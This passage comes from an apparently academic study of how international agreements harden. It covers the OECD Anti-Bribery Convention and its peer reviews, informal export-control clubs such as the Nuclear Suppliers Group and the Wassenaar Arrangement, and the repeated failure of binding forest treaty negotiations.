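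The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies, and foreign ones listed on American exchanges, to bribe foreign officials. No other country had such a law, and some, including Germany, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. In a 1981 government survey, more than 30% of the responding companies that did business abroad said American firms had lost business because of the ban. Companies that wanted a weaker law had an incentive to report such losses, but a German rival could bribe foreign officials to win a contract without breaking German law.

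Business groups failed to get the ban repealed. Gutterman's *Easier Done Than Said* attributes this to strong American feeling against corruption after Watergate, which made it very hard for politicians to vote to allow bribery. Brewster thinks the law also survived because presidents rarely enforced it. The Justice Department and the SEC brought only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996. Some large companies, notably General Electric, decided they would be better off if their competitors faced the same ban.

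The United States had already tried to get an international agreement against foreign bribery. Talks at the United Nations failed over Cold War disputes and over whether to treat every payment to South Africa's apartheid government as illicit. Other GATT members refused to treat corruption as a trade issue. An OECD declaration of 1976 included a general principle against bribery, but nobody followed it up. In 1988 Congress told the president to try again with the other OECD members.

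### From "meaningful steps" to a crime

An ad hoc working group began in 1989, and its members' commitments became steadily more precise.

| Date | Text | What governments agreed to do | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Recommendation on bribery | Take "concrete and meaningful steps", including a look at tax rules | No |
| 1996 | Recommendation on taxes | Re-examine tax deductions for bribes, with the intention of ending them | No |
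| May 1997 | Revised Recommendation | Propose criminal laws by April 1, 1998, and negotiate a treaty by the end of 1997 | No |
| November 1997 | Convention | Make foreign bribery a crime and accept monitoring | Yes, from February 1999 for the first countries to ratify |

A U.S. Congress report on the treaty says the OECD adopted the 1994 recommendation at American urging. The United States also pressed for action outside the OECD. According to the American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S. Efforts to Combat Foreign Corrupt Practices*, a U.S.-EU summit agreement urged EU members to carry out the recommendation, and American diplomats proposed a matching declaration at the United Nations.

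By 1997 the main dispute was over how to make foreign bribery a crime. The United States wanted each country to change its own law quickly along agreed lines. France and Germany wanted a treaty, which American officials suspected was a way to delay. The OECD's Revised Recommendation included both approaches and set deadlines for each. Governments were to open treaty talks at once and finish by the end of the year, and to submit criminal legislation to their parliaments by the following April. A delay in the treaty talks would therefore not have excused a government from changing its law.

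Negotiators from 33 countries, five of them outside the OECD, adopted the convention on November 21, 1997, and ministers signed it that December. It covers only people and companies that pay bribes, not the officials who take them, who remain subject to their own countries' laws. It now has 46 parties.

### Why governments agreed to be bound

*Values and Interests* (Abbott and Snidal, 2002) argues that the turning points in this history make sense only if moral values and material interests are considered together. American exporters had an interest in binding their rivals, but the rivals' governments had an interest in refusing, so interests alone do not explain why those governments gave in.

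Public anger made refusal harder. Naím's *Corruption Eruption* describes the scandals of the early 1990s. A former minister and a senator went to jail in France, accusations of corruption weakened support for Spain's government, and two British ministers resigned in 1994. The scandals mostly concerned domestic corruption, so they influenced the OECD talks only indirectly. But a minister whose colleagues were under investigation could not easily defend a tax deduction for bribes. Transparency International, a campaign group that a former World Bank official had founded in 1993, made sure that ministers were asked about such deductions.

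Once governments had accepted that foreign bribery was wrong, they had a practical reason to prefer a treaty to another recommendation. During ratification, Transparency International warned that no country was ready to be the first to have its exporters bound. The convention could therefore take effect only after five of the ten largest exporting countries, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten's combined exports, had ratified it, so that no large exporter had to take on the obligation alone.

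Governments may also have agreed quickly because they were promising less than it seemed. The convention requires a country to make foreign bribery a crime and forbids it to let economic interests or foreign relations influence a case, but it sets no number of cases that a country must bring. A government that planned to pass a law but not enforce it could sign with little worry, as long as nobody checked whether it was enforcing the law.

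### How the reviews work

The convention commits its parties to a program of monitoring, which the OECD's Working Group on Bribery carries out in phases.

| Phase | Start | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Around 1999 | Whether the country's law matches the convention |
| 2 | Early 2000s | Whether the country has the means to apply that law, and does so |
| 3 | 2010 | Enforcement, including how authorities handled particular cases |
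| 4 | 2016 | Enforcement again, with questions fitted to the country's own weaknesses |

Officials from two other member countries lead each review, with help from OECD staff. The country under review answers a questionnaire, and from Phase 2 on, the examiners also visit it. They meet prosecutors, police, judges and ministries, as well as companies, lawyers, journalists and campaigners, who may contradict the official account. These reviews cover more than the Basel Committee's, which grade only written rules.

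The examiners then present a draft to the whole working group, where the reviewed country can dispute it. The group adopts reports by "consensus minus one", so the country cannot block its own report unless at least one other government also objects, and any government considering this knows that it will be reviewed in turn. The OECD publishes the report with its recommendations, and the country must later tell the group what it has done about them.

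If a country does little, the group can ask for more frequent reports, write to its ministers, send a senior delegation, repeat the review or declare publicly that the country is failing, but it cannot fine anyone. Drago Kos, then the group's chair, said in 2015 that members are sovereign states and "we cannot literally force them to do anything". The group's reports are often blunt, though. In its Phase 3 report on Australia, the group complained that only one of 28 referrals to the federal police had led to prosecutions.

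### Britain and BAE

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office began to investigate whether the arms company BAE Systems had bribed Saudi officials to win an enormous contract for fighter jets and other equipment. In December 2006 it dropped the case. The government said Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop sharing intelligence about terrorism, and that this would have put British lives at risk. Campaigners challenged the decision in court and won in April 2008, but in July Britain's highest court ruled that the office had acted lawfully.

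The convention bars considerations of national economic interest and relations with another state from influencing a prosecution. It does not mention national security, and the British government relied on that omission. The working group said it had serious concerns and ordered an extra review of Britain, known as Phase 2bis. The report, published in October 2008, covered much more than BAE. Britain still relied on a patchwork of bribery laws, some a century old, which made it very hard to convict a company, and it had not yet convicted one of foreign bribery. The group said that if Britain did not change its law, foreign business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully.

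In April 2010 Parliament passed the Bribery Act, which took effect in July 2011. The Act makes a company guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a senior manager knew. The law is stricter than the American one in several ways.

The review probably deserves a good part of the credit, but not all of it. In 1998, Britain's official law reform body had recommended replacing the old bribery laws, and in 2003 ministers had published a draft bill, which failed. The working group's criticism gave ministers a reason to finish the reform. The criticism did not lead Britain to reopen the Saudi case. The United States pursued BAE instead, and in 2010 the company pleaded guilty there to making false statements about its efforts to prevent bribery and paid a $400 million fine.

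### Whether companies bribed less

An anti-bribery law gives companies a new reason to lie about paying bribes, so asking them directly is a poor way to evaluate the law. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, avoided this problem with a list experiment in a yearly survey of foreign companies in Vietnam. They randomly split the companies into two groups. One group saw a list of three harmless ways of speeding up a business license, such as hiring a law firm. The other saw the same list plus "paid informal charge to expedite procedures". Companies in both groups reported only how many of the items they had used, so none had to admit to any particular one.

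On average, the first group reported 1.629 activities and the second 1.882. The difference of 0.253 implies that about 25% of the companies had paid a bribe to register.

Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that entered Vietnam before and after Phase 3 began in 2010. The share that had bribed fell from about 30% to 22% among companies from countries in the convention and rose from about 21% to 27% among companies from other countries, a relative improvement of about 14 percentage points for the first group. Adjusting for industry, company size and similar factors raised this estimate to 19.3 points. Of that, 14.4 points came from a rise in bribery among companies from other countries, and only about 5 points came from a fall among companies covered by the convention.

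That fall came from companies based in countries that investigated or punished at least some foreign bribery. The British figure, for instance, fell from 45% to 24%, although the survey included relatively few British companies. Among companies whose home countries did nothing, bribery stayed about level, while their competitors bribed more. Jensen and Malesky infer that fear of a bad reputation kept these companies from bribing more, but that only prosecution made companies bribe less. Their estimate for the countries that did nothing is imprecise, and some of those companies may have feared American prosecutors more than a bad reputation. The calculation also assumes that bribery would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. Their data on bribes for government contracts, which involve much larger sums, were inconclusive.

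In *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) collected 1,445 known or alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019 to look for the same pattern worldwide. A country that prosecutes its own companies will seem more corrupt in such data, so they counted only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country. They found that bribery fell among companies whose home countries had entered Phase 3 and rose among competitors from countries that had not. Where the two groups competed most, the increase was nearly twice the reduction.

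When companies covered by the convention stop bribing, a bribe from anyone else is more likely to win the contract. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call this "regulatory leakage". It is a serious problem for the convention because China and India are not parties. The shift toward companies outside the convention appears with two quite different methods, but its exact size is doubtful because the data do not capture undiscovered bribes.

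The convention became binding in 1999, yet Crippa and colleagues found no similar effect from the Phase 2 reviews. The convention's parties pursued 259 cases from 2005 to 2009 and 641 from 2010 to 2014. Closer reviews seem to have mattered more than the treaty's legal force, although the treaty obliged governments to undergo them.

### Who does the enforcing

The law professor Daniel Tarullo argued in 2004 that no institutional design could make up for governments' weak incentives to enforce the convention. When a country prosecutes one of its exporters, it may lose jobs and contracts, while most of the people who benefit live abroad. Reviewers can point out that a government is not prosecuting, but they cannot change these incentives. Lady (2022) goes further, arguing that the American campaign against foreign bribery is bound to fail where it conflicts with other states' national interests.

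All of the parties to the convention have passed laws against foreign bribery, but Denler (2023), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments*, notes that only a small handful enforce them. In 2013 the OECD's secretary-general said that more than half of the parties had done little or nothing. Transparency International counted seven active enforcers in 2018, four in 2020 and only two, the United States and Switzerland, in 2022.

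The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Expansion of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* gives the usual reply, that the convention has still done far better than anyone expected, and credits the rigorous reviews. Britain's new law is good evidence for this, and so are France's reforms. France had barely enforced its law when the working group criticized it in 2012. In 2016 it created a new anti-corruption agency and a way to settle cases with companies, and in 2020 it collected about €2.1 billion from Airbus. The reviews were not the only cause, because French politicians were also tired of watching French companies pay large fines to the United States.

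Brewster argues instead that the convention worked mainly by allowing American prosecutors to go after foreign companies. Other governments had accepted that foreign bribery was a crime, so they stopped obstructing American cases and began to share evidence. The United States brought 428 cases between 1997 and 2016, more than ten times as many as in the previous twenty years, and seven of the ten largest penalties fell on foreign companies. Siemens of Germany paid $800 million and Alstom of France $772 million. The convention does not explain the whole increase, because a 2002 law against corporate fraud also helped prosecutors and more foreign companies had listed their shares in New York.

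The worldwide data fit her account. In 231 of the 1,445 cases, the United States was the first country to pursue the case even though neither the company nor the bribed official was American. All other countries together did this in 120 cases. If American prosecutors do much of the enforcement, Tarullo was right about most governments, but the convention could still succeed as long as one large market kept prosecuting.

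### The American pause

On February 10, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new investigations under the 1977 law for 180 days, except where the attorney general allowed it, and to review existing ones. The order said that excessive enforcement hurt national security and American companies' ability to compete. Since the 1970s, when no other country had such a law, American businesses had complained that it put them at a competitive disadvantage.

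The order is hard to reconcile with the convention's ban on considering national economic interest. Britain had avoided making an economic argument in the BAE case by citing only security. The working group can criticize the United States in a report, as it criticized Britain, but the threat that foreign partners might avoid a country's companies is less effective against the world's largest economy.

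In June 2025 the Justice Department issued new guidelines that allowed enforcement to resume. A senior official must approve each new investigation. Prosecutors are to focus on bribery that involves drug cartels and other criminal organizations, threatens national security or takes business from identifiable American companies, and to leave routine business practices alone. In October 2025 prosecutors added the parent company of Smartmatic, which makes voting machines, to an existing case over alleged bribes in the Philippines, and in November a Guatemalan telephone company agreed to pay $118 million.

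Giving priority to protecting American companies will probably lead prosecutors to focus on foreign ones, which would undo the even-handedness that Brewster thinks made other governments willing to cooperate. In another article, Brewster had hoped that American pressure would eventually lead to shared enforcement, as American trade sanctions had helped to produce the WTO's binding rulings. Prosecutors in Britain, France and Switzerland took a small step in that direction in March 2025, when they set up a joint task force on bribery.

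Congress has not repealed the 1977 law. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a company that paid a bribe during the pause could still face charges after the next president takes office in January 2029.

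## Export-control clubs that work without becoming formal

When a government stops a company from selling machinery to a suspected weapons program, a less scrupulous competitor may win the contract, as can happen when a government prosecutes foreign bribery. Export-control clubs try to reduce this risk by getting the main supplier countries to refuse the same buyers. The four main clubs have lasted between 30 and 51 years without a treaty, and only one has its own secretariat.

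The members of a club agree on a list of sensitive goods, and each member's own law requires companies to get a license before exporting them. Many of the goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Members also tell each other which licenses they have refused, which is known as denial notification. Some clubs also have a "no-undercut" rule, under which members promise to consult the government that refused a sale before approving the same sale themselves.

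### One refused sale

Suppose a trading company orders a flow-forming machine from a German manufacturer. These machines shape metal into thin, seamless tubes, which are useful in aircraft and in the centrifuges that enrich uranium for bombs. The machine is on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, so the manufacturer must apply for a license. German officials discover that the buyer shares an address with a company that has bought parts for a secret weapons program, so they refuse the license.

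Germany notifies the group's other members. A month later the buyer tries a Japanese manufacturer, and officials in Tokyo find the German notice. They must consult Germany before approving the sale. They can still approve it, since each government decides on its own licenses, but they would do so knowing about the notice. If the buyer asks for a less precise machine that is not on the list, a "catch-all" rule lets officials require a license when they suspect a link to a weapons program. The buyer's best remaining option is a manufacturer outside the group.

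The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, has a weaker rule. Under its *Basic Documents* (2015), one member's refusal to approve a sale does not oblige the others to refuse. A member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal has to tell the others only if the item is on one of the more sensitive lists, and it has 60 days to do so. If Germany refused to sell such an item, Japan could therefore sell it and inform Germany afterwards.

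### Four clubs and their predecessor

The United States, Britain and France conceived the first of these clubs, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), in 1949 to coordinate an embargo against the Soviet Union. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, it was informal too. But it was much stricter than its successors, because a member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc generally needed every other member's consent.

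| Club | What prompted it | Members | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1949–1994 | The Cold War | 17 at the end | Small secretariat in Paris |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | 7 at first, now 48, including Russia and China | None; Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records |
| Australia Group, 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | 15 countries at first, now 42 and the EU; neither Russia nor China | None of its own; Australia does the work |
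| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | The spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | 7 at first, now 35, including Russia | None; France distributes documents and hosts meetings |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | The end of COCOM | 33 at first, now 42, including Russia | Small secretariat in Vienna |

All four of the current clubs decide by positive consensus, including on whom to admit.

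India's test showed that a country could use nuclear technology supplied for peaceful purposes to make an explosive. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 already required its parties to make nuclear exports subject to inspection, and a committee of suppliers was working out how to apply this rule. But France, a major supplier, had not joined the treaty. Seven suppliers met in London in 1975 as an informal group, which allowed France to take part.

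According to the Australia Group's *History*, UN investigators found in early 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several governments responded by requiring export licenses, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get around them. The group began with Australia's proposal for a meeting to make the rules match.

The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime. It is strictest about rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. Under its guidelines, members should almost never export these, but the only outright ban is on exporting factories for making them.

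### Longer lists and stricter conditions

The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978 and then did almost nothing for 13 years. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq, which was a party to the NPT. Iraq had bought dual-use equipment that the group did not control and used it to build items on the group's list.

Members responded at Warsaw in 1992 by adopting a second list for dual-use goods and agreeing to notify each other of refused exports, according to the group's own history, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulates as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). They also made "full-scope safeguards" a condition for nuclear exports to countries without recognized nuclear weapons, which means a buyer must now let IAEA inspectors check all of its nuclear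 activities. Before that, a country could accept inspections at an imported reactor while running an uninspected plant it had built itself.

Both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime tightened their rules over time. In 1994 the suppliers agreed to refuse any sale they thought might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer was a party to the NPT. They added the catch-all rule in 2004, and a three-year review of the lists ended in 2013 with 54 amendments. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) notes that buyers of equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel must meet further conditions, such as giving inspectors wider access under an agreement called an Additional Protocol. The missile regime extended its scope in 1992 from nuclear weapons to include chemical and biological ones, and in 2003 it required members to have catch-all controls.

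The administration hardly changed. At the Warsaw meeting, Japan offered to house the secretariat's work in its Vienna mission, according to NonProArchive's *Page 13 from FCO 177-695* (2023), and the mission still does that work. The United States runs the information-sharing system and Germany hosts the website, but the group has no general budget. On the scale applied to the ferry ministers, it would score 2 for precision and 0 for obligation. It would score at most 1 for monitoring, because members report their own refusals and nobody inspects their licensing offices. The missile regime (MTCR) also has no provisions for verifying compliance, according to its website.

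Legal force came from the UN Security Council, which adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. The resolution requires every state, whether or not it belongs to a club, to enforce controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means to deliver them from spreading. States do not have to copy the clubs' lists, but doing so is an easy way to comply. The resolution does not deal with conventional arms, so it leaves out most of what the Wassenaar Arrangement covers.

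The EU goes further and writes the clubs' lists into a regulation that binds companies in all its member countries. As with the Basel standards, governments had no international legal duty to adopt the lists, yet an exporter can go to prison for ignoring them. Some non-members have adopted the lists too. China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its justice ministry said in 2024 that some of the items China controls come from the arrangement's list, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026). The clubs have hardened in effect, in that governments inside and outside them now require licenses for goods they once ignored.

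### Whether the controls stop weapons

It is much harder to tell whether the licenses prevent anyone from getting weapons. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study of all four clubs by the U.S. Congress's audit office, found that they often lacked the basic information to judge whether their actions worked. Members reported their licensing decisions late or incompletely. In the imaginary sale above, Tokyo would not know about the refusal if Germany had not yet reported it. Boese's *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak* reports a more positive view among specialists inside and outside government, who believed the clubs had set useful standards and kept dangerous goods from troublesome governments. The audit is good evidence of gaps in the notification system at the time, but it could not measure how many weapons programs the clubs had slowed.

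Studies of known weapons programs have a different weakness. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds that goods bought abroad for peaceful purposes and then diverted played a prominent role in the known cases of nuclear proliferation. This finding suggests that export controls target the right thing, since these countries needed foreign goods. The report counts all of these cases as failures of export controls, but a government that gave up after several refusals would probably not appear among them, so they cannot show how often controls succeed.

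Statistics do not solve the problem. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that so few countries have sought nuclear weapons that recoding a handful of events can reverse a study's findings, and that nobody can observe a world without the treaty. The same difficulties apply to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which adopted strict rules just as the Cold War ended and much else changed.

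The group may also get credit for what powerful states did. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on how suppliers, buyers and "thwarters" (states that try to stop sales) interact. In that account, the United States and the Soviet Union kept suppliers from competing in ways that would have helped more buyers get the bomb. If so, the group may have been mainly a tool of the two superpowers, and it should weaken when their successors stop cooperating.

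*Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1994) advised Congress that export controls cannot completely block weapons programs but can delay them and make them more expensive. This was an expert judgment rather than a measurement, but the most defensible estimate is still close to it.

Some analysts think COCOM did better than its successors. Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* (2025) summarizes an article by Olena Tregub and Marc DeVore, who contrast the Soviet Union's trouble getting around COCOM with Russia's ready access to Western electronics for its weapons. COCOM's veto over individual sales probably helped, but the Soviet economy was also far more isolated, and fewer countries made advanced electronics. The comparison is also not a fair test of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not directed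 against any country and includes Russia. Governments that restrict exports to Russia do so mainly through separate sanctions.

### Why members avoid a treaty

Informality has some advantages specific to export controls. Decisions to refuse an export often depend on intelligence reports and business secrets, which governments share more readily in a small closed meeting. The lists of controlled goods also need constant revision as technology changes, which is easier in an informal body. Most importantly, an informal club can choose its members. States negotiating a global treaty would find it hard to exclude the countries whose purchases it restricts, and many of those countries would want guaranteed access to technology in return for joining.

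China has promoted something like this at the United Nations. A resolution it sponsored in 2022 called for universal, non-discriminatory agreements on proliferation and objected to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. It passed with 88 votes, including those of Russia and South Africa, which each belong to three of the clubs.

Critics also call the clubs a cartel that protects its members' industries. The Elcano Royal Institute considers this unfair, and the comparison is weak in one respect, because a cartel restricts supply to raise its profits, while a government that refuses a license usually just loses its exporter a sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says almost all of its members' refusals concerned countries with nuclear programs not under inspection, but outsiders can't check this because the refusal notices are confidential. It is harder to answer the complaint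 that buyers must live with rules they didn't help write. *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) notes that the group's members now present it as providing public goods and helping peaceful trade, while developing states continue to criticize it.

### The exception for India

The clubs cannot punish members that break their rules. Russia exported nuclear fuel to India even though India did not accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. GAO called this a clear violation of Russia's commitments, but the other members could only object.

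In 2005 the United States decided it wanted nuclear trade with India too. India could not meet the 1992 condition without opening its weapons facilities to inspectors. In September 2008, after heavy American pressure on reluctant governments, the group agreed to let members supply India's civilian facilities. In return, India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones, accepted IAEA inspections of the civilian ones and promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

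The group had made an exception for the country whose test had led to its creation. Supporters could argue that the exception brought more of India's reactors under inspection and got India to tighten its own export controls. But it also made the rule look negotiable for a country with a powerful backer. This fits Stone's view of informality as a concession to strong states. Even so, the United States needed every member's consent, and it could not get India admitted to the group in 2016 because China blocked it. India joined the other three clubs between 2016 and 2018.

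### Russia's veto and the way around it

Deciding by consensus worked reasonably well while members agreed on the main dangers, but it was already causing trouble in the Wassenaar Arrangement before 2022. The UK government (2018), which chaired the arrangement that year, reported difficulty getting members to agree even on a public statement about their work.

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has vetoed important additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. Members still approve technical changes. At the December 2025 meeting, they updated entries on lasers and cameras and removed some temperature sensors, according to the arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But they could not agree on several major proposals for new controls.

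Governments that wanted the new controls began to adopt them separately. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the countries that wrote national lists, which could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on many of the same technologies and eased licensing for countries with equivalent rules. The EU normally copied what the clubs had agreed, so a Russian veto in Vienna also held up EU law. In November 2025 the EU published a list that, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, included items that EU governments supported but the clubs had not agreed on unanimously. Britain's matching rules took effect on December 16, 2025, the start date given in EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export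 Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells software for classifying exports, says specialists call this approach "Wassenaar Minus One". It resembles the OECD bribery group's "consensus minus one", except that the arrangement's members acted outside their own rule instead of changing it. They could do this easily because the arrangement is informal and no treaty obliged them to wait for everyone's agreement.

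Still, SIPRI observed in June 2026 that members had used the arrangement to discuss quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing before adopting these controls at home. SIPRI took the lack of interest in replacing the clubs as a sign that they remain useful. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because governments may keep attending meetings that require little of them.

China's foreign ministry accuses "certain countries" of turning the clubs into a new COCOM, and the parallel controls make that charge more plausible because a group of allies wrote them. China has expanded its own export controls far beyond the clubs' lists, partly in retaliation for American ones. The United States, long a leading member of all four clubs, has become less active. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. The arrangement's members, still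 bound by the consensus rule, planned to mark its 30th anniversary in Vienna in December 2026.

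## Forests and other cases where hardening stalled

The export-control clubs changed how governments act, without a treaty and with almost no staff. The UN Forum on Forests has a permanent secretariat in New York and is open to every UN member, but it cannot require them to protect forests. Since 1990 governments have repeatedly considered a binding forest treaty, and each time they have settled for more talks or a non-binding text.

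### A convention by 1992

In July 1990 the G7 leaders, meeting in Houston, said they were ready to start negotiating a global forest convention and wanted it finished by 1992. Their declaration, archived by the G7 Information Centre, also recognized every country's sovereign right to use its own natural resources.

President George H. W. Bush had proposed the convention. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Proposal for a Global Forest Convention* (1990) put the loss of tropical forest at about 27 million acres a year, and cited a recent study that estimated 40 to 50 million. Bush's model was the Vienna convention on the ozone layer, which asked governments for little more than research and cooperation in 1985 but led to binding cuts two years later. India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention* attributes the supporters' interest in a forest convention to self-interest.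 It says that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) felt left out of the other environmental treaties, and that Bush wanted to distract attention from American energy use. Such motives are hard to prove, though Bush did resist emission targets in climate talks at the time.

Malaysia and India led the opposition in the G77, the UN's bloc of developing countries. In India Environment Portal's *It really riles me to see developing countries pushed into a corner*, a negotiator on their side argues that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive report on the world's forests, that the talks had to cover all forests rather than only tropical ones, and that countries had a sovereign right to use what they owned. But Humphreys (1994) shows that the tropical forest countries also offered some conservation in return for money and technology. Shortly before the Rio summit of June 1992, Bush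 offered $150 million in extra forest aid, far less than they wanted.

The summit produced a text usually called the Forest Principles. FAO's *The UNCED Conference* gives its full title, which begins "non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles for a global consensus". Large environmental groups had arrived in favor of a convention. Two weeks later, according to Down To Earth's *Southerners win the Rio round*, WWF, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club no longer publicly supported one, apparently because groups from developing countries opposed it so fiercely.

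### The United States changes sides

In 1995 governments set up a temporary UN panel on forests, which met four times. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *4th Session of the CSD Intergovernmental Panel on Forests* (1997) records that by the last meeting, in February 1997, Malaysia and Indonesia had come to support a forest convention, as did the EU, Canada, Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica. The United States opposed starting negotiations. Its delegate said a convention might become an excuse for not solving problems on the ground, and might set standards at the level of the least willing country.

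Malaysia probably changed its mind because a treaty covering all forests would have protected its exporters from boycotts aimed only at tropical timber. The same change in scope may have discouraged the United States, since the treaty would also have applied to American landowners and timber companies. Brazil called the treaty a bid by "loggers and traders" to make their business look green. Most environmental groups also thought it was premature.

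Delegates could not agree on money either. Developing countries wanted a new global forest fund, which donor governments opposed. The panel ended by forwarding three options: continuing in existing bodies, creating a new forum, or starting treaty negotiations.

At a UN special session that June, India's environment minister said, "We do not need a forest convention." Down To Earth's *High drama* reports that the United States endorsed the G77's position, which treated a treaty as only one of several options. India Environment Portal's *A farce on forests* reported a prediction that the Europeans would get their convention in exchange for accepting a softer timetable for cutting greenhouse gases. No such trade took place. Governments chose another temporary body, the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, which met until 2000. In 1998 the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) adopted a forest action plan that,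 according to USINFO's *Joint G8 Statement on Forest Management*, committed members to monitor their own forests and help developing countries protect theirs.

The second temporary body could not agree on a treaty either, so in October 2000 governments created the permanent UN Forum on Forests. Treaty supporters got a promise that the Forum would consider within five years whether to recommend a mandate for a legal framework. When the time came, the United States and Brazil were again among the main opponents. In 2007 members instead adopted a "non-legally binding instrument on all types of forests". It set four global objectives, including reversing the loss of forest cover, and asked governments to report progress voluntarily. On the scale applied to the ferry ministers, the Forum would score 0 for obligation and consequences, and at most 1 for staff and monitoring.

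### A European treaty without a host

A regional forest treaty should have been easier to negotiate than a global one. FOREST EUROPE, a forum of ministers from 46 countries and the EU, had adopted non-binding resolutions since 1990, and in 2011 it launched talks on a binding agreement. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed 4th Session of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2013) shows that by the final session, in Geneva in November 2013, negotiators had provisionally agreed on every article about how countries should manage their forests. These articles were undemanding, since most required a country to have laws or policies on a subject such as forest health but let it decide their content.

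The talks broke down over who would run the treaty. The EU and Norway wanted FAO to run it, while Russia, Ukraine, Switzerland and others wanted the UN Economic Commission for Europe. The EU is a member of FAO in its own right but not of the commission, which probably explains part of its preference. Liechtenstein was a member of the commission but not of FAO.

The two sides also disagreed about how many countries had to ratify the treaty before it took effect. The EU supported a Ukrainian proposal for 35. Switzerland proposed 20, with no more than 15 from the same regional bloc. If only the 46 FOREST EUROPE countries took part, the Ukrainian proposal would have required at least 17 of the EU's 28 members to ratify, while the Swiss proposal would have required at least two.

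The session closed at 4:30 in the morning without a deal, and ministers did not adopt the treaty when they met in Madrid in 2015. The usual dispute between rich and poor countries over money played little part. Governments probably did not want the treaty badly enough to find a way to share a secretariat.

### Why the talks kept failing

Sovereignty doesn't explain much on its own about why a forest convention stalled, though many accounts blame it and developing countries invoked it at every stage. Between 1992 and 1997, Malaysia went from leading the opposition to supporting a convention, without becoming any less sovereign. Timber interests alone don't explain much either, because exporters were on both sides. The Canadian Pulp and Paper Association wanted a treaty, partly to get a common definition of sustainable forestry and encourage trade.

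Forests also lack a clear cross-border harm of their own. Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer harmed every country, whereas much of the damage from clearing a forest, such as erosion and lost timber, falls on the country that clears it. The main harms that cross borders are carbon emissions and the loss of species, and governments signed separate conventions on both at Rio. Humphreys describes rich countries as emphasizing global environmental problems and developing countries as concerned mainly with national ones. Yet the European talks got close to a treaty without settling this question, so it can't be the whole explanation.

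In *An Alternative Explanation for the Failure of the UNCED Forest Negotiations*, Davenport (2005) rejects the argument from sovereignty and looks at the sponsor, the powerful state that pushes a plan and bears much of its political burden. She uses interviews, documents and counterfactual scenarios to argue that the United States could have changed its opponents' minds, but would have had to give up more than a treaty was worth at home. This seems the best explanation for 1992. It also makes sense of the complaints about money, since forest countries had asked for more than anyone would pay. No group in the United States needed a forest treaty the way American exporters needed a bribery agreement, since the exporters were already under a ban and wanted their rivals to face the same one.

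Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, asks why governments created the UN Forum at all after the talks had failed so often. He calls it a "hollow entity" that they deliberately deprived of decision-making powers. He argues that a norm of environmental multilateralism makes it hard for governments to abandon joint efforts, even useless ones, and that states sometimes design "decoy" institutions to preempt real governance. On the Ecopolitics Podcast, he says governments can answer demands for a policy by pointing to the body they already have.

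The decoy argument fits the governments that opposed a treaty, but it fits the EU and Canada less well, since they wanted more and accepted the Forum as a compromise. A body can end up empty without anyone having wanted that. It can also develop in ways its founders didn't intend. The White House supported the IPCC partly to gain time, but the panel's first report helped bring about a climate convention.

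| Explanation | Evidence that would separate it from the others | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
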